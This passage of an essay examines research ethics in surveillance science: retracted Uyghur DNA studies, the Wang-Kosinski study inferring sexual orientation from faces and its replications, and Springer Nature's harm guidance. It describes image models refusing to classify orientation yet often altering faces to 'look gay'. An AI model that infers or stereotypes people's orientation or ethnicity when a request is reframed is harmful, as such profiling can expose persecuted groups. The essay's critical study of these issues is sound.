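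Wiley used a standard text for its retractions. Its *Retraction* (2024) of a paper on Mongolians in Xinjiang refers to "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported". It adds that participants had not agreed to public sharing of their data, so Wiley withdrew the data. The journal's *Retraction* (2024) of a paper on five Han populations in northern China has the same wording. The notices do not mention that one group faced persecution and the other was the country's majority.

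A retraction in *Scientific Reports* came closer to addressing the conditions in Xinjiang. In 2018 the journal published a study of 1,842 people from four of the region's populations. In *Author Correction*, Zhan, Adnan and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they had no consent to publish the participants' genetic data, and the journal removed the file. The editors retracted the whole paper in 2024. In their *Retraction Note* (2024), they explained that a police officer may have been on the team that took the blood, which might have prevented participants from choosing freely. Two authors disagreed with the retraction.

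If an officer's presence in the room can make consent doubtful, so can the knowledge that the police will hear who refused. Applied strictly, this reasoning would rule out nearly all research on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including studies of their illnesses. Editors could avoid this by asking for stronger evidence of free consent for studies that serve the police than for studies that serve the participants' health.

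*Forensic Sciences Research* published a study of Uyghur DNA whose authors said Danish rules did not require ethics approval for it. In its *Expression of Concern* (2024), the journal listed doubts about the approval, the anonymity of the data and the validity of the consent. The retraction notice, *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025), mentions only the approval. The publisher asked the authors' institution and the local ethics committee but could not establish whether Danish law had required approval, and it retracted the paper because of that uncertainty. It never announced a conclusion about whether the Uyghurs had consented freely.

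### Why editors relied on consent

Editors can ask for a consent form and compare it with the paper, but they cannot find out what a police laboratory in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, did with a table of DNA frequencies. Journals also already required consent and ethics approval, so editors could enforce a promise that the authors had made. Retracting a paper because of its possible use would have meant applying a new rule to old work. Springer Nature has since adopted guidance on research that may harm groups, but the general procedures that Wiley followed do not specifically cover genetic profiling.

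Moreau suspects that publishers also wanted to protect their business in China, though he told Radio Free Asia that he had no proof. The editor of another Wiley journal, *Annals of Human Genetics*, resigned in 2020 after the company declined to publish a letter he had written with Moreau and others proposing a boycott of papers from China. He said managers had told him that it could cause problems for their Chinese office. This offers some support for Moreau's suspicion, but it is one person's account of a dispute over a letter and does not show that money influenced any retraction decision.

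Relying on consent left Moreau's main complaint unanswered. He had asked Hart to judge the papers against the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and treating people justly, as well as the rules on consent. When Wiley began by checking the paperwork, Moreau objected that this was too narrow. A journal could pass such a check and still publish work by the police force persecuting the people studied.

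### A study with proper consent

*Y-Chromosomal Variation in Uyghurs from Kazakhstan Reveals High Paternal Diversity* (Zhabagin, Bukayev and colleagues, 2026) raises the question even though all the participants gave written consent, an outside ethics committee approved the plan, and none of the authors worked for the police. The researchers took blood from 596 Uyghur men in the south-east of Kazakhstan. They meant their results to help the country's investigators judge DNA evidence and to fill a gap in the history of Central Asian peoples.

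The researchers found no statistically significant difference between these men and Uyghurs in Xinjiang on the markers they tested. The populations may still differ, but the result means a laboratory could probably use the Kazakh data as a substitute for data from Xinjiang. The researchers published every individual profile, without names. As in the Havasupai case, the findings also describe people for whom the donors could not consent, here including Uyghurs across the border.

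A journal that considered only consent would have no reason to hesitate over this study. A journal that considered whether the study added to police capabilities would reach much the same conclusion, because the Chinese police already have far more Uyghur DNA than the study could give them. A study with equally good consent that offered a new and more accurate way to tell Uyghurs from their neighbours would be a harder case, and none of the retraction notices would help an editor decide what to do with it.

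### Whether retraction achieves anything

Retracting a paper does not take the samples away from the police or undo the papers that have already built on it. When *Human Genetics* withdrew the study of 38,000 men, the men's profiles were still in the Y-Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database, a German database that anyone could search online and that one of the paper's lead authors ran. In 2026 Zhabagin and colleagues could still use it to compare their results with almost 2,000 profiles from Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

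Databases are supposed to remove records that come from retracted papers. In 2023 an advisory board of the International Society for Forensic Genetics suggested also discarding any data that scientists had probably collected without consent. This would leave minorities less well represented, so a DNA profile that is common in an innocent man's town could look rare and be mistaken for strong evidence against him.

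Defenders of the field can point to such cases, and to others in which DNA has identified murderers or disaster victims. Even *Inside China's DNA dragnet*, an Australian research institute's study condemning China's mass collection, accepts that forensic DNA can solve crimes and save lives. Dennis McNevin, an Australian author of the *Scientific Reports* paper, told *Nature* that it was "not unusual" for police to help with this kind of research, and he is right that the field depends on them. But suspects benefit only if courts will listen to an expert who says a match is weak, and a Uyghur in an internment camp may never see a court. The argument is much stronger for the study in Kazakhstan than for those in Xinjiang.

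Some scholars worry that the campaign focuses too narrowly on China. Veronika Lipphardt, a historian of science at the University of Freiburg, agreed that China was the clearest example, but told The Intercept that police elsewhere, including in democracies, had collected DNA from marginalised people in similar ways. She and a colleague had written about the misuse of DNA from Roma. Moreau told the South China Morning Post that he concentrated on China "because this is where I see the biggest problems right now."

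Lipphardt's point is a good reason to check more papers, but it does not excuse the Chinese ones. Several of the retracted papers also had authors at European or Australian institutions. The proposed boycott is harder to defend because it would have punished Chinese scientists who had no connection to the police.

Moreau argues that retraction is worthwhile even if the data are never recovered. Publishing in an international journal brings authors credit, and when they are police officers, that credit goes to people who run the system. Retraction publicly withdraws it, which embarrasses scientists and may discourage others from taking part. The argument is weaker for papers by independent academics, because the police might use their findings without gaining any prestige.

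Springer Nature and MDPI both tightened their checks, which is some evidence that publishers responded. No one has shown that the retractions slowed DNA collection or protected anyone in Xinjiang. Moreau said in 2021 that he could not claim his work would solve the problem there.

### Recognising ethnicity from faces

Moreau also objected to research on software that sorts faces by ethnicity. In 2019 he and others asked Wiley to retract a paper from *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* that used photographs of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students to find facial features that distinguish the three groups. Wiley declined, but in September 2020 the journal published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. The Intercept reports that the notice dealt only with a possible misrepresentation of the data set and a figure, not with the objection to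 sorting faces by ethnicity.

The danger here is easier to see than in most of the DNA papers. Police need a sample and a laboratory to estimate ancestry from DNA, but a camera can scan everyone who walks through a station. Software that recognised Uyghurs could therefore identify them in cities where the police have no list of them. This risk would exist even if every student in the photographs had taken part willingly.

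A legitimate use is also harder to identify for a program that labels passers-by as Uyghur. Population frequencies can protect a defendant from a misleading DNA match, but the program offers the people it labels no similar protection. Engineers need photographs of many ethnic groups to check that face recognition works equally well for all of them. This check compares error rates between groups whose members have already stated their ethnicity, so it does not require software that guesses it.

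## The study that inferred sexual orientation from faces

Governments that persecute an ethnic minority often have records of who belongs to it, as the Chinese police do in Xinjiang, but few governments have a list of gay people. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, count 66 countries that criminalise same-sex sexual activity and six that can punish it with death. Software that picked out gay people from photographs would let the police in those countries identify them without such a list.

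In September 2017 two researchers at Stanford University, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, reported that software could infer sexual orientation from faces with some success. Their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* the next year. Wang and Kosinski described the paper as a warning about a danger that already existed.

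### How the study worked

The researchers started with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating website, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. They kept 35,326 that showed a single face clearly enough to analyse. These showed 14,776 people, all white, about half gay and half straight. The researchers classified each person based on whether they had told the website they wanted to meet men or women.

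The researchers used an existing face-recognition program, VGG-Face, which turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers so that it can recognise the same person in another picture. They then trained a simple statistical model to use those numbers to score how likely each person was to be gay, and tested it on people whose pictures it had not seen. Human judges looked at the same kind of pictures for comparison. The figures below show how often the model or the judges could tell which of two people was gay.

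| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one photograph of each person | 81% | 71% |
| Model, five photographs of each person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges, one photograph of each person | 61% | 54% |

The researchers also tried the model on Facebook pictures of gay men who had "liked" pages such as "I love being gay", and reported similar accuracy. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, describe the result as somewhat weaker.

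### What the percentages measure

The figure of 81 per cent means that when the researchers took one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gave the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time. The figure does not mean that the model labelled 81 men in 100 correctly. Ranking a pair is easier than picking gay men out of a crowd, because one man in each pair is known to be gay and no cutoff score is needed.

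To label individuals, the police would have to choose a cut-off score. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a model that ranks 81 per cent of pairs correctly can label about 73 per cent of each group correctly with a single cut-off. One that ranks 91 per cent of pairs correctly can label about 83 per cent.

Suppose a test is right 80 per cent of the time for gay and straight people alike, and the police apply it to 100,000 people, of whom 5 per cent are gay. It flags as gay 4,000 of the 5,000 gay people and 19,000 of the 95,000 straight people. Of the 23,000 people it flags, only 17 per cent are gay.

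Gelman and his co-authors made the same point assuming a more accurate test and a smaller minority. If 4 per cent of people are gay and the test is right 90 per cent of the time, 27 per cent of the people it flags as gay are gay. Even a test that identified every gay person would have to classify about 96 per cent of straight people correctly for half of the people it flagged to be gay.

A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's defence of the study, last updated in 2022, describes 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, scored by a model about as accurate as theirs was with five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Gelman and colleagues wrote that nothing in the study suggested that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That is right for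 a cut-off low enough to catch most gay men, but not for a very strict one. Police who arrested only the ten highest-scoring men could have been right about nine of them, but would have missed the other 61 gay men.

### Why a state might accept the errors

The test is wrong about 83 of every 100 people it flags, so a fair court could not convict anyone based on it. But a persecuting government may only want to know whom to investigate. In the example with 100,000 people, police who searched phones at random would find one gay person in every 20 searches. If they searched only the people the test had flagged, they would find one in about every six. The test would narrow the search much as the Census Bureau's block counts did in 1942.

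The errors would mostly harm the 19,000 straight people, who might lose their jobs or be beaten before they could convince anyone of the mistake. Some officials might welcome the errors, because an accusation of homosexuality can ruin a journalist or an opposition politician, and a computer-generated score is hard to disprove.

The test could also harm people without identifying anyone. In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) argues that the idea that a government can invade people's privacy in this way is enough to frighten the groups it targets. A gay man who believes that cameras can recognise him as gay may stay away from an HIV clinic, whether or not they can.

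Police who can seize phones or pose as users of a dating app already have more reliable ways to identify gay people than a face test. The test would help them most if they could run it on a whole country's passport photographs and find people they had no reason to suspect. But it might not work on those photographs, because the model may have learned more from how people pose and dress for a dating site than from their faces.

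### Faces or photographs

Wang and Kosinski thought much of the difference lay in the face itself. They reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians larger jaws than straight women. The outline of the face alone was enough to identify the gay man in more than 70 per cent of pairs of one gay and one straight man, and the lesbian in more than 60 per cent of the equivalent pairs of women. They wrote that their results gave "strong support" to the theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation.

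Two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often, and young gay men were less likely to have beards. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow picked out the lesbian 63 per cent of the time. Six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as hair length and working outdoors, raised accuracy to 70 per cent, almost equal to the model's 71 per cent with one photograph. They gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the model was more accurate than for women.

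They also suggested that the differences in jaws and noses came from the camera angle. In their view, straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. They based this on the average faces Wang and Kosinski published, and did not measure the angles of individual pictures.

Leuner tested both explanations on 20,910 dating-website pictures of people from many countries. Using one photograph of each person, his version of the model correctly ranked 68 per cent of pairs of men and 77 per cent of pairs of women. The original model had been more accurate for men than for women. Leuner thought the difference might be explained by the inclusion of some straight transgender women in his data.

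Leuner then blurred each picture until it was a grid of 25 coloured squares. A model trained on these still ranked 63 per cent of the men and 72 per cent of the women correctly. The shape of a jaw cannot be measured in such a picture, so some of the information must lie in its colours and lighting. But glasses, beards and camera angle did not explain everything. The model did about as well with men when he balanced the two groups for glasses or for facial hair, and the angle of the head was only weakly related to sexual orientation.

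Leuner's results also fit poorly with the hormone theory. The outline of the face was among the most predictive features in the original study but among the least predictive in his. If hormones shaped the faces of gay people in a consistent way, one would expect the same features to be predictive in both sets of pictures.

A second replication strengthened the case that presentation explained the results. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang covered dating-site pictures so that only a thin border of background was visible. A model could still classify people's sexual orientation better than chance from the border, or from just three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in each picture.

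An anonymous psychologist also raised doubts about the original data, in a complaint that Gelman published in his blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. The psychologist's collaborator had re-analysed the files that Wang and Kosinski put online. After the collaborator shuffled the records and repeated the published steps, the model ranked fewer than 57 per cent of pairs correctly. Gelman had not checked this work. Wang and Kosinski had altered the files slightly to protect the people in them, but had said this should make only a minimal difference. The two replications used other pictures, so the basic finding does not depend on these files, though the size of the original effect might.

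The replications make it fairly certain that the pictures people choose for dating profiles contain some information about their orientation, but they are much weaker evidence that a street camera or a passport office could obtain it. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors cite studies in which people judging orientation did no better than chance when pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were the same for everyone. A man hiding his orientation from the police also has good reason not to dress and pose like an openly gay American looking for a partner. On dating websites, where the evidence is strongest, a government would have little need for the test because users state whom they want to meet.

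### How the paper passed two reviews

Stanford's ethics board approved the study. Under American rules, boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying findings, so it had little reason to discuss what a foreign police force might do with the study's findings. More than a dozen experts in sexuality, psychology and artificial intelligence read the manuscript before the researchers submitted it, and the journal accepted it after peer review.

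*The Economist* reported the results on 9 September 2017, before the journal had published them. Two large American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, jointly called the research "junk science". In SBS's *LGBT+ groups call out study that says sexual orientation can be detected*, GLAAD's Jim Halloran said that technology could not identify anyone's orientation, and that the model had found only a pattern among white gay people who were out and used dating sites. He also called the study "reckless". Research can be both unsound and reckless, since police can arrest people on the basis of a test that does not work.

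Within days one of the journal's editors, Shinobu Kitayama, confirmed that "an ethical review is underway", according to The Outline's *That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review*. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, cleared the paper that same month.

The "ethical review" was narrower than its name suggests. KQED reports that the association examined documents from the researchers to confirm that Stanford's board had vetted the study properly. A spokesperson said the association took this extra step because the photographs were sensitive. The journal therefore checked the work of a board that was not supposed to consider the main danger, and nothing in the association's public account suggests that the association considered that danger. Editors took a similar approach to the DNA studies of Uyghurs, concentrating on consent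 forms.

The journal could have done more without rejecting the paper. It could have asked the researchers to add a sentence to the abstract on how many straight people such a test would wrongly flag, or to remove the hormone theory, which was not necessary for a warning about privacy.

### Publishing as a warning

Wang and Kosinski wrote that the results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They gave two main reasons for going ahead. The first was that companies and governments were already using software to infer personal traits from faces, so gay people and lawmakers deserved to know what it could do. The second was that the study gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to misuse it, because it relied on public pictures, existing software and standard methods.

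The second reason is largely sound as a claim about technique, since a competent engineer who had the idea could have built the same model. With the permission of Stanford's board, the researchers put their data and code online after removing the positions of facial features and adding small errors to the numbers. These precautions were meant to protect the people in the photographs and would not have stopped a government from training a model on its own pictures.

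Kosinski and Wang had weaker evidence that the danger already existed. They cited press reports and patents, which show that companies were interested in reading traits from faces, but a patent does not prove that a product works or that any police force has bought it. Greggor Mattson, a sociologist and one of Gelman's co-authors, also doubted that the warning was new. He commented on Gelman's post that queer artists and organisations, and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, had already been studying the problem.

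The study may also have made such products more credible, because someone selling the police a device to detect gay people could now cite Stanford researchers, a leading psychology journal and a figure of 91 per cent. Leuner reports that Todorov feared that merely talking about reading character from faces could encourage repressive governments to try it. Kosinski and Wang increased this risk by writing that modern science supports the main claim of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face. There is no public evidence that any government has acted on the paper.

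A warning is useful only if it tells people what is dangerous, so the uncertainty about faces and grooming also weakens the defence. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is much the same if the model detects style, because people make many choices about their appearance without thinking. That is a fair answer for someone whose dating pictures are public. But someone who believes that the shape of his jaw gives him away will conclude that he can do nothing, even if the danger lies in the photographs he posts and he could at least decide which ones to make public.

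The lack of a remedy is the hardest part to defend. Kosinski had issued a similar warning in a 2013 paper showing that Facebook "likes" revealed intimate traits. Within weeks, he and Wang write, Facebook stopped making likes public by default. The timing does not prove that the paper was the cause, but Facebook could fix the problem by changing a setting, and nobody can do that for a face. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy laws or technology can fully protect people, and conclude that the safety of gay people depends on tolerance and human rights. This may well be true, but it does not help a man in a country that already punishes gay sex.

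Later research makes it seem even less likely that people can protect themselves. Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring a picture did not reliably hide the information, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people. Dating websites could, for instance, make it harder for outsiders to download profile pictures in bulk. This would hinder a foreign government or a private company more than a government that can order the website to hand over its files.

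The argument for publishing a finding as a warning is strongest when the danger is real, little known and possible to reduce. The Facebook paper met these conditions better than the study of faces did. Wang and Kosinski could still have told the public that ordinary software could sort dating pictures by sexual orientation better than chance, without presenting this as a discovery about gay people's faces.

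### What current models can infer

Image models have improved greatly since 2017, and anyone can now query one in plain language. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) summarises research in which such models inferred people's location, social class and way of life from seemingly harmless pictures. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave their system ten photographs from each of 251 volunteers. It beat human judges by 15 per cent on abstract traits such as personality, and took about three and a half minutes per person, while a human needed more than eleven. The 12 traits they tested did not include sexual orientation.

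Models can also infer personal attributes from behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and found that models did this more accurately than human judges. The models' explanations were often unreliable. They cited objects such as a mobile phone as clues when those objects had made the guesses worse. A police officer who asked such a model why it had flagged someone might therefore get a convincing but false answer.

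The study by Datta and colleagues came closest to the original. They tested image models from Google and OpenAI that were already somewhat dated, and used computer-generated faces to avoid experimenting on real people. When they showed the models a single face from a set of 150 and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both always refused to answer. When they showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the models refused more than 90 per cent of the time.

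But the same models would often alter a face to make it "look gay" or "look straight". Google's model almost never refused, and OpenAI's refused between 17 and 30 per cent of the time, depending on the set of faces. Although the researchers had told the models not to add flags, symbols or other people, a separate program could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy.

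These figures measure how consistently the models apply a stereotype, not whether real gay people look like the altered pictures. There appears to be no published figure for how accurately the models of 2025 and 2026 can infer orientation from real faces. Refusals protect people mainly from casual users, since a government can train its own model, as two researchers could in 2017. A system that can read captions and recognise friends and places across someone's photographs is probably more dangerous than one that analyses only a face, because it can work even if orientation has no link to facial features.

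### How computing conferences responded

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which for a long time judged papers almost entirely on technical merit. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. Reviewers could refer a troubling paper to separate ethics reviewers. The next year they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed harmful effects on society. In 2023 the organisers adopted a code of ethics under which nobody should use surveillance to predict protected categories, which in many countries include sexual orientation.

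NeurIPS goes further than Stanford's ethics board by telling researchers to consider what others might do with a result. But an impact statement would have changed little, since Wang and Kosinski already discussed the danger to gay people at length. An ethics reviewer could have helped more by asking whether the evidence supported the claims about faces and what readers should do about the warning. The NeurIPS rules would not have applied anyway, because the study appeared in a psychology journal.

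Reviewing papers individually also works best when the danger is obvious from the title. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined decades of papers from a leading conference on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, and the patents that cited them. Most of the papers and patents analysed dealt with extracting information about people, usually about their bodies. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that could enable surveillance rose fivefold. Many authors referred to people only as "objects" to detect or track.

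The field grew enormously over the same period, so the rise in numbers does not by itself show that researchers became more interested in surveillance. A citation in a patent also does not show that anyone built the product or that the paper was essential to it. A method for tracking pedestrians can help cars avoid them as well as help police follow them. Still, the study strongly suggests that surveillance does not depend on just a few reckless researchers.

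The study of sexual orientation is an example. Most of its model's technology came from VGG-Face, a general program for recognising people, which caused no comparable outcry. Conference reviewers would probably scrutinise a paper with "sexual orientation" in its title but have less reason to scrutinise a better method for recognising faces, although that method could add more to what the police can do.

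## Springer Nature's guidance on research that may harm groups

The journals that dealt with the Uyghur DNA papers and the study of faces mostly checked consent and ethics approval. In 2022 Springer Nature, which publishes about 3,000 academic journals, told its editors they could also consider whether a paper might harm the group it describes.

### The editorial and the document behind it

Most researchers learned of the change from an August 2022 editorial in *Nature Human Behaviour*, "Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans". The journal's chief editor, Stavroula Kousta, wrote on Twitter that principles of benefit and harm should apply to all research about humans, not just research with human participants. The editorial said that harm to the people studied may sometimes outweigh the benefit of publishing.

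The rules are in a longer document, Springer Nature's *Editorial Principles and Guidance*. *Nature* had already discussed it in an editorial on 14 June, according to Horizons' *More ethics in human research*. The publisher distinguishes direct harm, such as an injury to a participant, from indirect harm, which results from publication. Its examples of indirect harm include stigmatising a vulnerable group and using results for "public policies that undermine human rights". American ethics boards are not supposed to weigh indirect harm of this kind, but Springer Nature's editors may do so even if a board has approved the study. They can take outside advice, and can refuse a paper if a substantial risk of harm outweighs the benefits.

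Part of Springer Nature's guidance comes from anthropology. The publisher lists the American Anthropological Association's 2012 ethics statement among its sources. The guidance also says that harm "can occasionally supersede the goal of seeking or sharing new knowledge", which is close to a sentence in the association's 2009 code.

The wording seems not to have changed since 2022. The copy online in March 2026 has the same criteria that critics quoted in 2022, and the access dates in its bibliography are all from March of that year. In August 2026 Springer Nature's *Editorial policies* page still referred authors to the document. But it described the document's subject more narrowly, as harm that results from "discrimination in the assumptions or framing, methodology, interpretation or presentation of the research", a description that does not cover a sound finding that a government misuses.

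### What the four criteria cover

Editors may ask for changes to a manuscript, or "in severe cases" refuse or retract it, on any of four grounds:

- Criterion I covers content that assumes one group is inherently superior or inferior to another.
- Criterion II covers content that undermines the "rights and dignities" of a person or group, or that people could reasonably perceive as doing so.
- Criterion III covers text or images that directly or indirectly disparage a person or group.
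- Criterion IV covers submissions that "embody singular, privileged perspectives", exclude a diversity of voices and present those perspectives as generally valid.

The protected characteristics include race, national or social origin, sex, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and disability, along with any other "socially relevant" grouping. The publisher gives no example of a severe case.

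These criteria cover three different problems. Insulting language, which falls under criterion III, is the easiest to deal with because an editor can usually have the author replace the offending words without changing the results. The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the criterion broader than it needs to be, because a reader could claim that an unflattering result disparages a group however politely the author reports it.

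Criterion I covers claims of inherent superiority, such as those in Robert Ritter's work on Sinti and Roma. It concerns what a paper assumes, so it shouldn't affect a researcher who measures a difference between groups in income or test scores without ranking their worth. The criterion may also be largely unnecessary. The psychologist Bo Winegard pointed out in *The Fall of ‘Nature’* (Quillette, 2022) that if racism is "scientifically unfounded", as the publisher writes, editors can reject racist work for being unfounded.

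Sound findings that others could misuse are the hardest to classify. Only criterion II could cover them, depending on what "undermines" means. On a narrow reading, a paper undermines people's rights only if it argues against those rights. On a broad reading, it also does so if it makes those rights easier to violate. The 1941 dot map of Amsterdam's Jewish residents contained no insults or arguments, so none of the four criteria would cover it on the narrow reading. The broad reading would cover the map, but it could also cover the block-level census tables that minorities use to challenge electoral boundaries.

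Criterion IV may be aimed at authors who assume everyone shares their own group's outlook. It has little to do with preventing research from enabling persecution, because the police can use a paper regardless of how many perspectives it includes.

Apart from the criteria, the publisher expects authors to have considered the implications of research on human groups, including inadvertent ones, and to put their findings in context to reduce misuse. The duty is stricter for research on sex, gender and sexual orientation. If someone could use such research to undermine a group's rights, the authors "must have explicitly considered such risk" and ways to reduce it, and the article should reflect this. The stricter rule would have covered Wang and Kosinski's study of faces, but not a study that sorted faces by ethnicity or religion, which would pose much the same danger.

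### A study of crime among migrants

Suppose a criminologist submits a sound study of conviction rates by migrant status. In one year, 15 of every 1,000 adult migrants were convicted of a crime, compared with 10 of every 1,000 other adults. But 40 per cent of the migrants are young men, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In both groups, the rate is 30 per 1,000 for young men and 5 per 1,000 for everyone else. The whole difference therefore comes from age and sex.

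Springer Nature asks authors to define their categories, so the criminologist would have to say whether "migrant" means someone born abroad, a foreign citizen or a person without a residence permit. It also asks them to explain whether they controlled for confounding variables, meaning other differences between the groups that could account for a result. An editor could ask her to put the comparison by age and sex in the abstract, next to the raw rates. If she had called migrants "a criminal element", the editor could ask her to remove the phrase under criterion III. Criterion I would not apply, since she assumes nothing about anyone's inherent worth.

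Criterion II might apply, because a government could quote the raw rates to justify detaining migrants, and a critic might argue that the study could therefore be perceived as undermining their rights. But every improvement the editor can ask for makes the paper both more accurate and harder to misuse, so the editor has little reason to reject it. This would still be true if some of the difference had remained after the adjustment.

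Winegard doubted that editors would apply the rules consistently to work on crime. He expected them to treat a paper on the share of crimes committed by black Americans as racist, but not to treat a paper on men's share as hostile to men. An editor could check for this inconsistency by imagining the same manuscript about a different group.

### A method for finding members of a banned religion

Suppose a computer scientist submits a paper about a program that estimates, from public social media posts, whether the writer belongs to a religion the government has banned. He built it to measure how many believers now practice in secret. The program works, and he writes about the believers with respect.

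Criteria I, III and IV do not apply, and criterion II applies only on the broad reading. The author could meet the duty to provide context by adding a paragraph that condemns misuse, but the police could ignore the paragraph and run the program. Better context does almost nothing to make a working tool less dangerous, though it does help with the crime study, where the danger comes from how people interpret it.

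The publisher's consent rule would not help much either. It requires explicit consent for research on clinical, biomedical or biometric data, and social media posts are usually none of these.

An editor could still refuse the paper under the general provision about substantial risk. But the publisher doesn't advise editors on how to judge that risk. For example, it doesn't suggest asking whether the government already has such a program, or whether the author could report the number of believers without releasing the means of finding them. Germany's advisory committees would reach the relevant question sooner, because they ask whether a risk is new.

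Springer also has a separate policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, for information that others could directly misapply to threaten "public health, safety or security", crops, animals or the environment. It lists biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats as concerns but allows that there may be others. An editor could argue that mass arrests threaten public safety, but few would think of looking there. The policy would be useful here because it lets editors send a manuscript to reviewers specifically to assess the risk of misuse, which this one needs. Palgrave, another Springer Nature imprint, also lists harmful content and dual use separately in its *Editorial Policies*. The program falls under both, but an editor may well check only one.

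The best outcome would probably be to publish the estimated number of believers and the program's error rate, but withhold the program and the phrases it relies on. If the program were the paper's only contribution and the police had nothing like it, the editor should reject the paper.

### Objections to the guidance

Critics most often complained that the terms are vague. Winegard asked what an editor should do with a finding that gay men have more sexual partners on average than straight men, which might encourage a stereotype but might also help doctors prevent infections. The journalist Jesse Singal, who first criticised the rules in 2022 and returned to them in *You Can’t Write Vague And Censorship-Friendly Editorial Guidelines*, thought they would make it easy to suppress almost any controversial research. The philosopher Peter Singer was milder, writing in the Bangkok Post article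 *Research ethics on non-human subjects lacking* that there was "ample scope for varying interpretations", some of them favourable to academic freedom.

The complaint is fair, but it does not invalidate the guidance, since editors routinely apply vague standards, such as whether a result is important. A few worked examples would remove much of the uncertainty, but oddly, the publisher has not added any.

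A second objection is that editors will judge papers by their own politics. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed" and said he would no longer review for it, publish in it or cite it. Winegard asked how progressives would react if conservative Catholic editors rejected research that might weaken the family. Ceci and his colleagues' 1980s experiment on ethics boards gives this objection some support.

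In FIRE's *Nature Human Misbehavior*, the writer Jonathan Rauch doubted that editors told to prevent social harm would have published Evelyn Hooker's research in 1956, because most people then thought gay people were the danger. That year Hooker, a psychologist, tested whether experts could tell gay people from straight people by reading anonymous personality assessments, and they could not. Her work helped persuade American psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness in 1973.

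Rauch thinks researchers should consider harm. He once urged a prominent researcher to drop a book chapter that, even if empirically sound, would have damaged race relations. He objects to letting a few editors make that decision instead of leaving it to many researchers. When many researchers decide, no single person's prejudice can block a subject. But this does not help with the program for finding believers, because its author has already decided to publish and one publication is enough to enable harm.

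Critics also feared that outside groups would use the rules to suppress findings about themselves. The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals* warned that groups with political, economic or religious interests could try to have unwelcome findings "corrected" or retracted, since almost anything can be described as a harm or an affront to dignity. The journal had promised in its editorial to consult "advocacy groups where needed". Urs (2022), in *Ideological Mandates in Publishing*, called such consultation a conflict of interest and asked what the journal would do about petitions to retract a sound paper.

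Singer's article shows how quickly a campaigner can use such guidance. The publisher also calls for respect for "the rights of non-human life", and Singer argued that if those words meant anything, one of its journals should retract a 2021 study in which researchers had isolated and stressed young monkeys. His case may be a good one, but he was asking for a retraction under rules only a few months old.

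A government could do the same. The list of protected characteristics includes national origin and political beliefs, with no exception for people in power. Officials could complain that a study of internment camps disparages their nation or their party. A sensible editor would dismiss the complaint, but this might be harder if the publisher had business in that country. The editor could at least cite a statement by medical editors against geopolitical intrusion on editorial decisions, which SpringerOpen, the company's open-access brand, endorses.

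### The editors' replies

The editorial promised that editors would use the guidance "cautiously and judiciously", and said that protecting controversial research was as important as preventing harm.

The publisher went further in a statement to The College Fix, an American news site, which reported it in *Nature journal defends decision to avoid scientific research that causes harm*. A spokesperson said the document was "guidance, and not policy", and that it concerned researchers' assumptions and how they drew conclusions, not their results. The spokesperson said results "should be shared no matter what they are", provided the research met ethical standards. The company also said it would not remove published articles, or edit them without keeping the original available, but the guidance lists removal among the actions editors may take.

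Later in 2022 the journal's editors published a second editorial. According to Zivony's *‘Grimpact’* (2024), they repeated that they would not use the guidance to suppress controversial or offensive views. Kousta defended the guidance again at a conference on censorship in Los Angeles in January 2025. According to the biologist Jerry Coyne's summary in Why Evolution Is True, *Day 2 of USC conference on ideology in science* (2025), she said the concern was with conclusions, not clear results, and with groups whose rights international treaties protect. She also said a journal could reduce harm by printing a commentary beside a paper. Coyne objected that results and conclusions are often hard to separate, and that nobody had asked her for an example of a paper the journal should refuse.

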